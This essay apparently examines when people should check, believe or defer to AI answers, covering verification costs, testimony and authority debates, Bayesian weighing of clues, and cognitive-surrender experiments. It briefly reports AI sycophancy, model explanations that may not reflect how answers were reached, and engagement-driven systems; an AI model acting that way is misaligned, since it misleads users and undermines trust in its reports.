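Some evidence suggests that models adapt their reasoning to the problem. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models which two variables determined the outcome of a series of trials. With three variables, and so three possible pairs, the models mostly tested the pairs one by one. With 16 variables and 120 pairs, they more often went through the trials and crossed out the pairs that each trial excluded. The researchers call this resource rationality and note that it appeared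 without any explicit reward for saving computation. But a model trained only to be right might switch because the second method leads to fewer mistakes, whether or not it saves computation.

Models do much worse when several questions compete for the same computation. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models maths exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions, a point value for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used fewer tokens on later ones and almost entirely ignored the point values. In ten-question exams, about a third of their tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even with a large budget for that question alone. When told to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but didn't shift them towards the questions worth more points. On the longest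 exams, every model would have scored higher by dividing the budget equally among the questions.

Models may also persist longer than people when they are failing. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early, while models wrote more when they failed. Whether this is irrational depends on who bears the cost. If developers rewarded a model only for right answers, continuing doesn't reduce its reward, however slim its chances, but the user pays for the extra tokens.

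### Is an AI answer worth checking?

A person who receives an AI answer must similarly decide whether to check it. Suppose that 5% of answers to a certain kind of question are wrong, that acting on a wrong one causes a loss of 100, and that a check catches 80% of errors. Assume for now that correcting an error causes no further loss once the user has found it. A check then prevents a loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 on average, so it is worth making if it takes time and effort worth less than 4. The next table varies the error rate and the size of the loss for a check that takes time and effort worth 2.

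| Error rate | Cost of an error | Check is worth up to | Should the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4 | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | 0.8 | No |
| 20% | 100 | 16 | Yes |
| 5% | 10 | 0.4 | No |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 | Yes |

When an error costs 100, the user should stop checking once the error rate falls below 2.5%. Relying on unchecked answers is then rational, even though the user knows some will be wrong. As the last row shows, even a very reliable system needs checking if an error would be costly enough.

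*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a more general formula that includes the work of correcting an error. If the user has to redo the task at a cost of 30 and succeeds 75% of the time, catching an error is worth 0.75 × 100 − 30 = 45 instead of 100. The check is then worth 0.05 × 45 × 0.8 = 1.8, which no longer justifies its cost of 2. False alarms would reduce its value further.

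Their model also explains why people with similar skills may behave very differently. In the original example, a check that costs 2 is worth making for someone who would catch 41% of errors, since it saves 2.05, but not for someone who would catch 39%, since it saves 1.95. A check can also be worthwhile for an employer but not for the worker who makes it. If an error costs the firm 100 and the worker only 10, a check that saves the firm 4 saves the worker 0.4, which is less than the 2 it costs to make. Skipping the check is then rational for the worker, so the firm can't solve the problem just by hiring more rational workers.

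To apply the rule, users need to know how often the system is wrong, how much they would lose from an error, how many errors their check would catch and how much effort the check takes. The error rate is usually the hardest to find out, and a published average can mislead. Suppose that four fifths of a user's questions are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are unusual, with an error rate of 21%, so the average is 5%. Suppose also that an undetected error loses the user 100 units of value, and that a check uses up 2 units and catches 80% of errors. Checking everything then gains the user an average of 2 units per question. Checking only the unusual questions gains 2.96, averaged over all questions.

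Users who never check an AI system's answers don't learn its error rate, so early checks can have value beyond catching errors. If 5% of answers were wrong and each check had an 80% chance of catching an error, 75 checks would have less than a one in twenty chance of finding no errors. A user who gets that result has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, at least for questions of that kind.

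More information is worth getting only if it might change what one does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put language models in the user's position and let them pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, the result could not have changed the next decision, but six of the seven models still paid for the test.

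### Can assumed costs excuse anything?

Suppose a user skips a check with a benefit of 4 and an apparent burden of 2. A defender of the user's rationality can say that checking is tedious and that its real burden is 5. If another user makes a check with a benefit of only 1, the defender can say that this user enjoys checking. With enough freedom to assume burdens, a defender can describe any behaviour as rational, so the standard rules nothing out.

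Ma and Woodford raised this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article about resource rationality. They complain that there is no principled way to decide which limits to assume, and that different studies assume different ones. Lieder and Griffiths accept that a poor result might come from a poor method, a tight limit or both, but reply that researchers must base the limits on evidence or test them. Researchers could, for instance, time the user's checks and find out what the user would pay to avoid equally tedious work. If checking really costs the user 5, a tool that lowers the cost to 3 should make the user start checking.

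People can do worse than limits measured in this way would allow. In some experiments, people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn more if they make more correct judgements per minute. They gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most. They might do this because they hate making mistakes, but that explanation would need its own test. The reply is weaker when researchers adjust the assumed limits after seeing the behaviour, which Lieder and Griffiths's method allows when a prediction fails. Lieder and Griffiths say their aim is to discover how the mind works, not to prove that people are rational.

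Researchers can more easily specify the constraints in advance for a language model, because they can count its tokens and state the budget and the rewards. When Fan and colleagues made the easy questions worth the most points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower if the hard questions came first than if the easy ones did. The questions, points and budget were the same in both orders, and skipping to an easy question takes very few tokens, so tiredness or boredom can't explain the difference.

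## When, and how far, should a person believe what an AI system says?

A user who decides that an AI answer isn't worth checking still has to decide how strongly to believe it. Suppose someone scans the front of an old family photograph and asks an AI system whether it dates from before 1950, and the system says yes. The same answer could have come from an uncle or from a laboratory test of the paper. People rely on an uncle's word and on a measurement for different reasons, and an AI answer has something in common with each.

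### Somebody's word or an instrument reading?

We learn from testimony when we learn something because a person says it. Much of what we know about history, science, politics and one another comes from testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a view on which a speaker who tells people something also assures them of it, as though adding "Take my word for it!" The listener can then refer doubters to the speaker. For example, if a listener's uncle says when a photograph was taken and a cousin disputes the date, the listener can reply, "Ask my uncle."

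Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can give such an assurance. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom an assertion is a commitment that the speaker must be ready to justify and act on. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child can't really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady's argument has three steps:

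1. To assert something is to act, and whoever asserts it is responsible for justifying it to others.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second step. Sparrow and Flenady argue for it by claiming that a responsible being must be capable of remorse, and that we can tell real remorse from pretence only in something with an expressive face and body. Readers who reject this reason can still accept the argument if they have another reason to think machines aren't responsible.

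Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. They think people overlook this "testimony gap" because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already. The person vouching doesn't need to know exactly how the machine works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform well over time and have a record of sound judgement. But they can't avoid responsibility for a wrong output by blaming the machine.

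The conclusion seems too strong. Brandom himself describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured and aren't green. Yet Brandom allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. Likewise, a user who has seen the AI system date fifty photographs correctly has some evidence that its date for the fifty-first is right, whoever is responsible for that answer.

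Sparrow and Flenady can reply that this user has now vouched for the system. But if vouching requires only evidence of reliability, the gap concerns who must answer for a false belief, which may still have been reasonable to hold. Who must answer still matters a great deal to a patient whose doctor passed on a machine's wrong diagnosis.

If an AI answer is like a thermometer reading, the system only has to be reliable for a person to be justified in believing it. It doesn't have to take responsibility for the answer. But the comparison is imperfect, and Freiman (2023) rejects classifying the output of conversational AI as either instrument readings or testimony. Accounts of instruments are about signs, such as the height of a column of mercury, whereas a chatbot answers in sentences. Accounts of testimony usually require a speaker who intends to communicate.

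It is also harder to know that an AI system is reliable. Duede, a philosopher of science, argues that a model's past results cannot justify believing that it is reliable, and neither can the general success of deep learning, the technique behind language models. Physicists know why mercury expands, so they can predict how a thermometer will behave at temperatures nobody has tried. Nobody may have a similar explanation for a neural network's results. If the AI system dated the fifty photographs by their white borders, it may misdate one whose border somebody has trimmed off.

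Still, a track record can surely justify some confidence, since people had good reason to take aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. The trimmed photograph shows only that this confidence shouldn't extend to questions very different from those in the record.

Scientists seem to need more than reliability from one another. Koskinen (2023) writes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers largely agree that scientific collaboration requires trust, and that people can trust only those they can hold accountable. But Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

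When a person is deciding how strongly to believe an answer, accountability matters mainly as evidence that the answer is accurate. An uncle who would be embarrassed by a mistake has a reason to be careful. An AI system that loses nothing by being wrong needs something else to keep it accurate, such as thorough testing by its developers.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone so much better placed than you to know about a subject that their view deserves special weight. Whether someone is an authority depends on who is asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much zoology. Jäger adds that the gap has to be substantial. We wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

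Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out a simple argument that language models can't be authorities. An authority must know or understand more than a novice, and that requires beliefs, which language models lack. The philosopher Rico Hauswald identified three possible responses: deny that models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of authority. He chose the third. On his functional account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth, whether or not the model believes them.

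This definition may be too broad. Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. A defender could add Jäger's condition that an authority must be able and prepared to help people with their questions. This condition excludes tree rings but arguably not chatbots.

Mizrahi also objects that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it is true, so their outputs shouldn't be treated as signs of the truth. But a pocket calculator has no regard for truth either, and it is reliable. Testing can show whether a model is reliable on a given subject. Mizrahi's other objection is that models can't take responsibility for their outputs, but that has more to do with blame than with whether the outputs are good evidence.

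Bell doubts that redefining authority helps anyone with practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe. He proposes leaving the definitions alone and reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, much as chemists use balls and sticks to reason about molecules. A conclusion about the human carries over to the AI system under three conditions, which Bell adapts from the philosopher Mary Hesse:

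- The human and the AI system resemble each other in observable ways, such as having a track record.
- In the human case, the conclusion holds because of those features.
- No known difference between the two would break that connection.

Suppose a second AI system says the photograph dates from after 1950. If two historians disagreed like this, the user would compare their track records, ask what other historians think and look for signs of bias. These checks help show who is more likely to be right. They don't depend on the historians having intentions, so they also apply to the two AI systems.

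Judging agreement between AI systems takes more care. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, they are right nearly 99% of the time when they agree. If one copies the other, the figure stays at 90%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Bell's method can allow for this, because the user can imagine two historians who learned everything from the same textbook.

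Bell's main illustration is the philosopher Amber Ross's work on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Patients reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so Ross adapts the conditions for deferring to such experts. Deferring to an opaque AI system requires at least that neither people nor more transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, that transparent systems can't practically do it, and that nobody could explain the opaque system in the time available. A more literal adaptation would require only that nobody had done the task before. Bell points out that this would excuse people from checking something easy just because nobody had bothered to.

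Bell accepts that this method works poorly for questions about how a system is built, such as whether a certain kind of training makes its answers more trustworthy. Imagining a human witness also doesn't make the AI system able to answer for its mistakes.

### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

Suppose the user accepts that the AI system is an authority on old photographs, but also has evidence of their own. According to pre-emption, the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, while according to the total evidence view, the user should weigh the verdict together with those reasons.

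The main argument for pre-emption appeals to track records. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that if you let a more reliable authority's judgement replace yours, your rate of mistakes falls to the authority's, and that if you defer any less than this, your rate stays higher. Linda Zagzebski made this argument central to the debate about belief.

If a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 70 correctly, with independent mistakes, they will disagree on about 34 questions, and the system will be right on about 27 of those. A user who always follows the system gets 90 right. A user who keeps their own answer on half of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets about 80.

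Pre-emption doesn't require unconditional obedience. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor whose advice used to be sensible tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, and you should then stop treating her as an authority. Zagzebski also says that replacing your reasons doesn't mean ignoring them, though Jäger doubts that people can keep what they consider a good reason in mind without using it.

The calculation shows that users shouldn't override the system at random, but few people would defend doing so. A user who overrode it only when their own evidence was unusually strong might get more than 90 right. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that users can't tell when they are right and the system is wrong.

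### Objections to pre-emption, and Lange's alternative

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI makes three familiar objections to pre-emption more serious.

Authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different route and height, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons for the original plan. Lange thinks people are especially likely to assume that an AI system has taken their reasons into account, because it is so often right and its reasoning is hidden. But a system given only the front of a photograph can't have taken into account what is on the back, however good its record.

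Another objection is that pre-emption can keep people deferring to bad authorities. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that someone raised among white supremacists will probably choose white supremacists as authorities, and under pre-emption they should then set aside the reasons that might change their mind. Jäger replies that a genuine authority must be better placed to know, which racists are not, but he admits that this doesn't help people who choose the wrong authorities. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what people see, and that they lack the signs by which people recognise a bad authority, such as hesitation and self-doubt.

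The point about missing signs seems overstated for chatbots. They often express doubt, and a user can expose some of their errors by asking the same question in different ways and comparing the answers.

The remaining objection is that a person who pre-empts gives up good grounds for a belief and may get nothing comparable in return. Lange's example is a doctor who drops their own medical reasoning in favour of an AI diagnosis without knowing which features the system weighed most heavily. This is a serious problem with a program that only labels scans, but a language model can also give an argument for its diagnosis. The experiments with hidden hints showed that such an argument may not be how the model reached its answer, but the doctor can still judge whether the argument is good.

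Lange therefore defends a total evidence view. By default, a person should defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
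- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the requirements for being an authority, though some medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come close. A system that falls short can still provide evidence. If it is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a user with no other information should be 60% confident in its answer.

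The four conditions are a good guide to when to stop and think, but not to what to believe afterwards. An aunt's vague memory and a date written on the back of the photograph are both evidence the system didn't consider, but they deserve very different weight. Lange suggests that the person either give the system the new evidence and ask again, or weigh that evidence against the system's conclusion themselves. Asking a chatbot again is easy, but chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a changed answer may reflect how the user phrased the question. People who weigh the evidence themselves need to do some arithmetic.

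### How strong does a clue have to be?

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a photograph dates from before 1950, and initially considers yes and no equally likely. If the system is right 90% of the time on such questions, whichever answer is correct, the odds that a yes from the system is right are 9 to 1.

The aunt then says she vaguely remembers posing for the picture in the fifties. Suppose such a memory is twice as likely if the photograph is from after 1950 as if it is older. Bayes' rule then halves the odds in favor of the system's answer from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the answer is still about 82% likely to be right.

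Suppose that instead of hearing from the aunt, the user turns the photograph over and finds "June 1953" in pencil. People sometimes write down the wrong date, but suppose such a note is 20 times as likely on a later photograph. The odds are now 9 to 20, so the system's answer is only about 31% likely to be right.

| Clue against the answer | Odds that the answer is right | Probability that it is right |
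|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 to 1 | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| 5 to 1 | 9 to 5 | 64% |
| 9 to 1 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 9 to 20 | 31% |

Someone who pre-empts stays at 90% in every row. If the user only has to choose between "before 1950" and "after 1950", pre-emption and total evidence lead to the same answer until the clue reaches 9 to 1. A weaker clue can still lead to different actions. If the user will print the date in a family history only if it is at least 85% likely to be right, they should print it despite the aunt's memory under pre-emption, but not under the total evidence view.

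Some defenders of pre-emption would say that the pencilled date is not a counterexample. Jäger discusses a reply by the philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who imagine an astronomer predicting that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. On a clear evening, a layperson looks for it and can't see it. In their view, once the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question no longer falls within the authority's domain, so pre-emption doesn't apply. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even if the prediction were correct and the layperson saw the comet.

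The reply also doesn't help with the aunt. Under it, the question stays within the system's domain because her memory is less reliable than the system, so the user should remain 90% confident. But her memory is still evidence, and it should lower the user's confidence to 82%.

All these figures assume that the clue is independent of the system's mistakes. Suppose instead that the clue is a hairstyle in the picture, and that this hairstyle was more common after 1950. The system may already have taken it into account. The user then needs to know how often the system is right when it answers "before 1950" despite such a hairstyle. If that is 90% of the time, the hairstyle should not change the user's confidence, and lowering the figure to 82% would count the clue twice. The true figure could also be below 90%, since photographs with conflicting signs are harder to date.

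Jäger is not convinced that it is double counting to rely on both an authority's belief and one's own evidence, at least when the person and the authority agree partly for the same reason. He argues that the fact that an authority believes something because of a piece of evidence is a different reason from the evidence itself, and he doesn't see why the two couldn't support the belief together. But even if the reasons are different, one can make the other redundant. If a good forecaster has read the barometer and says there is an 80% chance of rain, looking at the same barometer is no reason to go up to 85%.

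The user may also overrate a clue. If they treat the aunt's vague memory as a 20-to-1 clue, they will be 69% confident that the photograph is from after 1950, when it is 82% likely to be older. In 82% of such cases, they will choose the wrong answer where pre-emption would have given them the right one.

Pre-emption can therefore be the better policy for people who judge their own evidence poorly, just as a simple rule can beat a complicated one when data are scarce. Suppose that some of the clues a user judges to be worth 20 to 1 really are, and the rest are worth only 2 to 1. Overriding the system then makes the user right more often only if at least 63% of those clues are as strong as they seem. This is consistent with the total evidence view, because a habit of overrating clues is evidence that the user should take into account, though people with this habit may not know they have it.

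### When the source gives a probability

AI systems can also state how confident they are. The simplest rule for using such a number is to adopt it. On this definition, you treat a source as an expert on a claim H if your credence in H, on learning the source's credence, becomes the same:

P(H given that the source's credence in H is x) = x.

Many people treat a weather app this way, becoming 70% confident of rain when it gives a 70% chance. This resembles pre-emption, but the formula covers only what to believe when the source's credence is all one has learned. It doesn't require someone who then sees black clouds to ignore them.

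The rule fails as a general policy when a source is not certain that it is the better one. Imagine a sailor who wants to adopt all the probabilities given by whichever of two forecasting systems, Blue and Green, is better. Blue gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that Blue is the better system. On the supposition that Blue is better, the sailor must give that claim a probability of 1, but adopting all of Blue's probabilities would mean giving it 0.8. So the sailor can't follow the rule, even though a little uncertainty of this kind is no reason to ignore a good forecaster.

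The philosophers Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their colleagues propose a weaker standard, which they call total trust. For every quantity and every threshold t, if you learn that the source's estimate is at least t, yours should be too. The standard also applies to claims, since a claim can be counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, which makes an estimate of it a credence.

Suppose the sailor starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain and knows that a cautious forecasting system will output 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. If the system outputs 0.9, the sailor can be certain of rain. The sailor doesn't adopt the system's number, so the system isn't an expert in the stricter sense. But the sailor's credence of 1 is at least 0.9, as total trust requires. If the system outputs 0.2, the sailor's credence falls to 0, which also satisfies total trust because it is no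 higher than 0.2.

Dorst and his colleagues prove that you totally trust a source exactly when, for every possible decision, you would be at least as happy to have it made with the source's credences as with your present ones, using your own utilities in both cases. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the source to be at least as accurate as you are, by every measure of accuracy that rewards honest reports. You can totally trust a source on one subject, such as the weather, without doing so on every subject.

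Total trust involves comparing the source's credences with the ones you have before hearing from it. It would be better still to learn the source's credences, combine them with everything else you know and then decide for yourself, so total trust doesn't favour pre-emption.

Total trust also depends on what else you know. Suppose the AI system reports 90% confidence in its answer about the photograph. After hearing from the aunt, the user should be only 82% confident in that answer, so they no longer totally trust the system on this question. They would still do better to bet at even odds on the system's answer than on the aunt's memory. But if printing the date requires 85% confidence, they shouldn't rely on the system's 90% to decide whether to print it.

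The theorem also assumes that the source's credences serve the user's own goals. An AI system designed to keep people using an app could have very accurate beliefs and still make bad decisions for them.

### Believing a proof that is too long to read

Sometimes a person can believe an AI system's result without relying much on the system. Suppose an AI system produces a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture in ten million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

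*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day several independent checks had succeeded and Lean's community had certified the proof as correct. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also used computer checks to confirm both the proof and a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

Even people who never read the proof have excellent reason to believe the theorem, because the proof passed the checks. That reason depends very little on how reliable the AI system is. Suppose, far too pessimistically, that only one in a thousand AI proofs of famous conjectures were correct, and that the checks let through one in every million faulty proofs. A proof that passed would still be correct about 99.9% of the time.

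Believing the theorem because Lean has checked its proof is like believing an instrument. Lean's track record is one reason to trust it. Another is that it applies fixed logical rules to each step, so people know why it works, which they often don't with a neural network.

But Lean can't establish that the statement it has checked is the famous conjecture. To confirm that, people have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter than the proof, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. They can vouch for this part of the work in the way Sparrow and Flenady require, because others can ask them to justify their judgement.

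Pre-emption and the total evidence view agree about this case. A mathematician may have had respectable reasons to suspect that the conjecture was false, but they would be far too weak to matter once the proof had passed. The checker's verdict is enough for the mathematician to know that the conjecture is true, but they will have to study the proof to understand why. Jäger points out that good teachers don't usually want pupils to replace their own reasons with the teacher's verdict, because they want the pupils to see where those reasons went wrong.

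## What do people do when an AI answer is at hand?

A user who copies an AI system's answer may have weighed it carefully or hardly read it. An observer can't tell which from the copying alone, and if the answer is right, copying it was probably sensible. This makes it hard to show that people rely on AI too much. Researchers have to compare what users do with what a rational person in the same position would do.

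### How to tell good reliance from bad

Researchers usually say that people rely on AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this in some form. According to the review, measuring trust instead fails because people may trust a system only because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Counting how often people agree with an AI also fails, because they may have reached the same answer alone.

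A problem with the usual definition is that nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in such cases, and chooses between them.

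Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal grew up in the same small town, and that each of them disagrees with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no questions about history. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 questions about the whole country but only 25% of the 40 about the town, so the person is right on the other 75% of the town questions. A rational decision-maker follows the AI on the national questions and the person on the local ones, which gives 54 + 30 = 84 right answers on average.

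| | Follows AI on national questions | Follows AI on local questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 84 |
| Ann | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 64 |
| Ben | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 58 |
| Cal | 50 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 61 |

Ann loses 20 right answers by relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Ben follows the AI 60 times, as often as the rational decision-maker, but on the wrong questions. All 26 of his lost answers are discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Cal has both problems. Someone who follows the AI 80 times, as Cal does, can get at most 74 answers right, by following it on every national question and 20 local ones. So 10 of Cal's 23 lost answers are reliance loss and 13 are discrimination loss.

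To compare experiments, the framework divides each loss by the largest possible gain from having both sources instead of only the better one. Here that gain is 84 − 64 = 20, so Ann's reliance loss becomes 1 and Ben's discrimination loss becomes 1.3.

Even the rational decision-maker accepts six wrong answers about the country and rejects ten right ones about the town. These 16 decisions are inappropriate reliance under the usual definition, but not under the one Guo and colleagues propose, because nobody could do better with the same information.

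The kind of loss matters because Ann needs to hear that the AI is less reliable than she thinks, while Ben needs help recognising which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it slightly too much, but nearly all of the gap between their score and the ideal score came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The size of that gap is less certain, because the main method of calculating the ideal score uses hindsight about individual cases and so sets it too high. A more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

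Another reanalysis shows how an experiment can fail to test people's judgement. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this that always following its answer worked better than almost anything else they did. Participants who considered when to disagree with it were therefore likely to do worse.

### Three experiments on surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish two ways of using an AI answer. In cognitive offloading, people hand part of a mental task to a tool while staying in charge of the whole. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the tool's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people for surrender, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example of such a puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen,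 and the task is to find the price of the pen. Most people think of 20 cents first, but the answer is 10 cents.

Each participant got seven puzzles. Those with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

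The last figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have been wrong equally often without it, a faulty chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least 26 of every 100 consultations. In many of the other cases, it may only have confirmed a mistake. The number of right answers lost could be lower than 26, since people are more likely to ask for help with puzzles they find hard.

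Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. Deference to the chatbot produced the gain of 25 percentage points when it was correct, though Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarizing the research, concludes that deference, rather than AI itself, was the danger. Averaged over correct and faulty answers, people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Some of their extra confidence was therefore justified, but they overrated their accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

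In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle. The table's first column covers everyone, and the other two cover people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

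| Condition | No chatbot | Correct chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but hurried people consulted it slightly less often than unhurried people and followed its wrong answers about as often. Time pressure lowered accuracy in every condition, but hurried people who used a chatbot that gave correct answers still did far better than unhurried people without one.

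Pay and feedback made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Without them, people followed 87.6% of the right answers and 80.0% of the wrong ones, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. With them, people followed 92.2% and 57.7%, a difference of 34.5 points. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so it is unclear which of the two helped. People who had both also had less to gain from the chatbot. Across all such participants in the third experiment, accuracy was 63.3% on puzzles with the chatbot and 64.2% on the puzzle without it.

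Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. The intelligence test may have partly measured whether people could solve the puzzles themselves, which makes a wrong answer easier to notice.

Shaw and Nave counted every case in which someone followed a faulty chatbot as surrender. This happened in 73.2% of consultations with a faulty chatbot. But some of those people may have checked the answer and missed the error, and others may have already settled on 20 cents before the chatbot gave them the same answer. Shaw and Nave didn't measure how hard participants thought before accepting an answer. The figure also leaves out people who accepted a right answer without thinking, even though that fits Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender.

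### Does AI add a third system of thought?

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Someone who says 20 cents at once is using System 1, while stopping to do the sum takes System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, cognition that takes place outside the brain. On their account, a question can go from System 1 to System 2, as when someone senses that 20 cents is wrong. It can also go to System 3, whose answer may feed into the person's own thinking or replace it.

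The main evidence for a third system of thought is that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. But any source that people consult and usually believe would have this effect. If a textbook's answer key had random misprints, students who used it would do well where the key was right and badly where it was wrong, yet we wouldn't call the key a system of thought. Two systems seem enough to explain the students' behavior. They may look up answers out of habit (System 1) or because they have considered how reliable textbooks are (System 2).

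In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often with pay and feedback as without them. Shaw and Nave think this experiment counts against the explanation that people deferred only because they thought the chatbot was accurate. But if that explanation were right, feedback that exposed the chatbot's errors should have weakened their deference, and it did. People also had at most seven puzzles in which to learn that the chatbot was unreliable, and it was right on about half of those.

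A better test would give some participants a chatbot and others a person who is right equally often. If people checked the chatbot less, or were more confident in its wrong answers, that would be evidence that AI has a special role in thought. Older research gives a hint of this, since people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. But people in such studies could often compromise between the two opinions, which doesn't help when the answers are 10 cents and 20 cents.

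De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that two-system models, which Shaw and Nave want to extend, rest on critical assumptions that are poorly conceived. One of these concerns how people switch from intuition to deliberation. Adding a third system makes this problem harder, because the theory must then also explain when people switch to a chatbot. "System 3" is still a handy label for a source that answers almost any question in seconds. The experiments show how much people's answers depend on such a source, but a third system isn't needed to explain the results.

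### Was it irrational to follow the chatbot?

Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because the best policy can be to defer to a system that does better than you. Their participants had no reason to suspect that hidden instructions made the chatbot give wrong answers half the time. Ordinary assistants now solve puzzles like the one about the pen almost every time.

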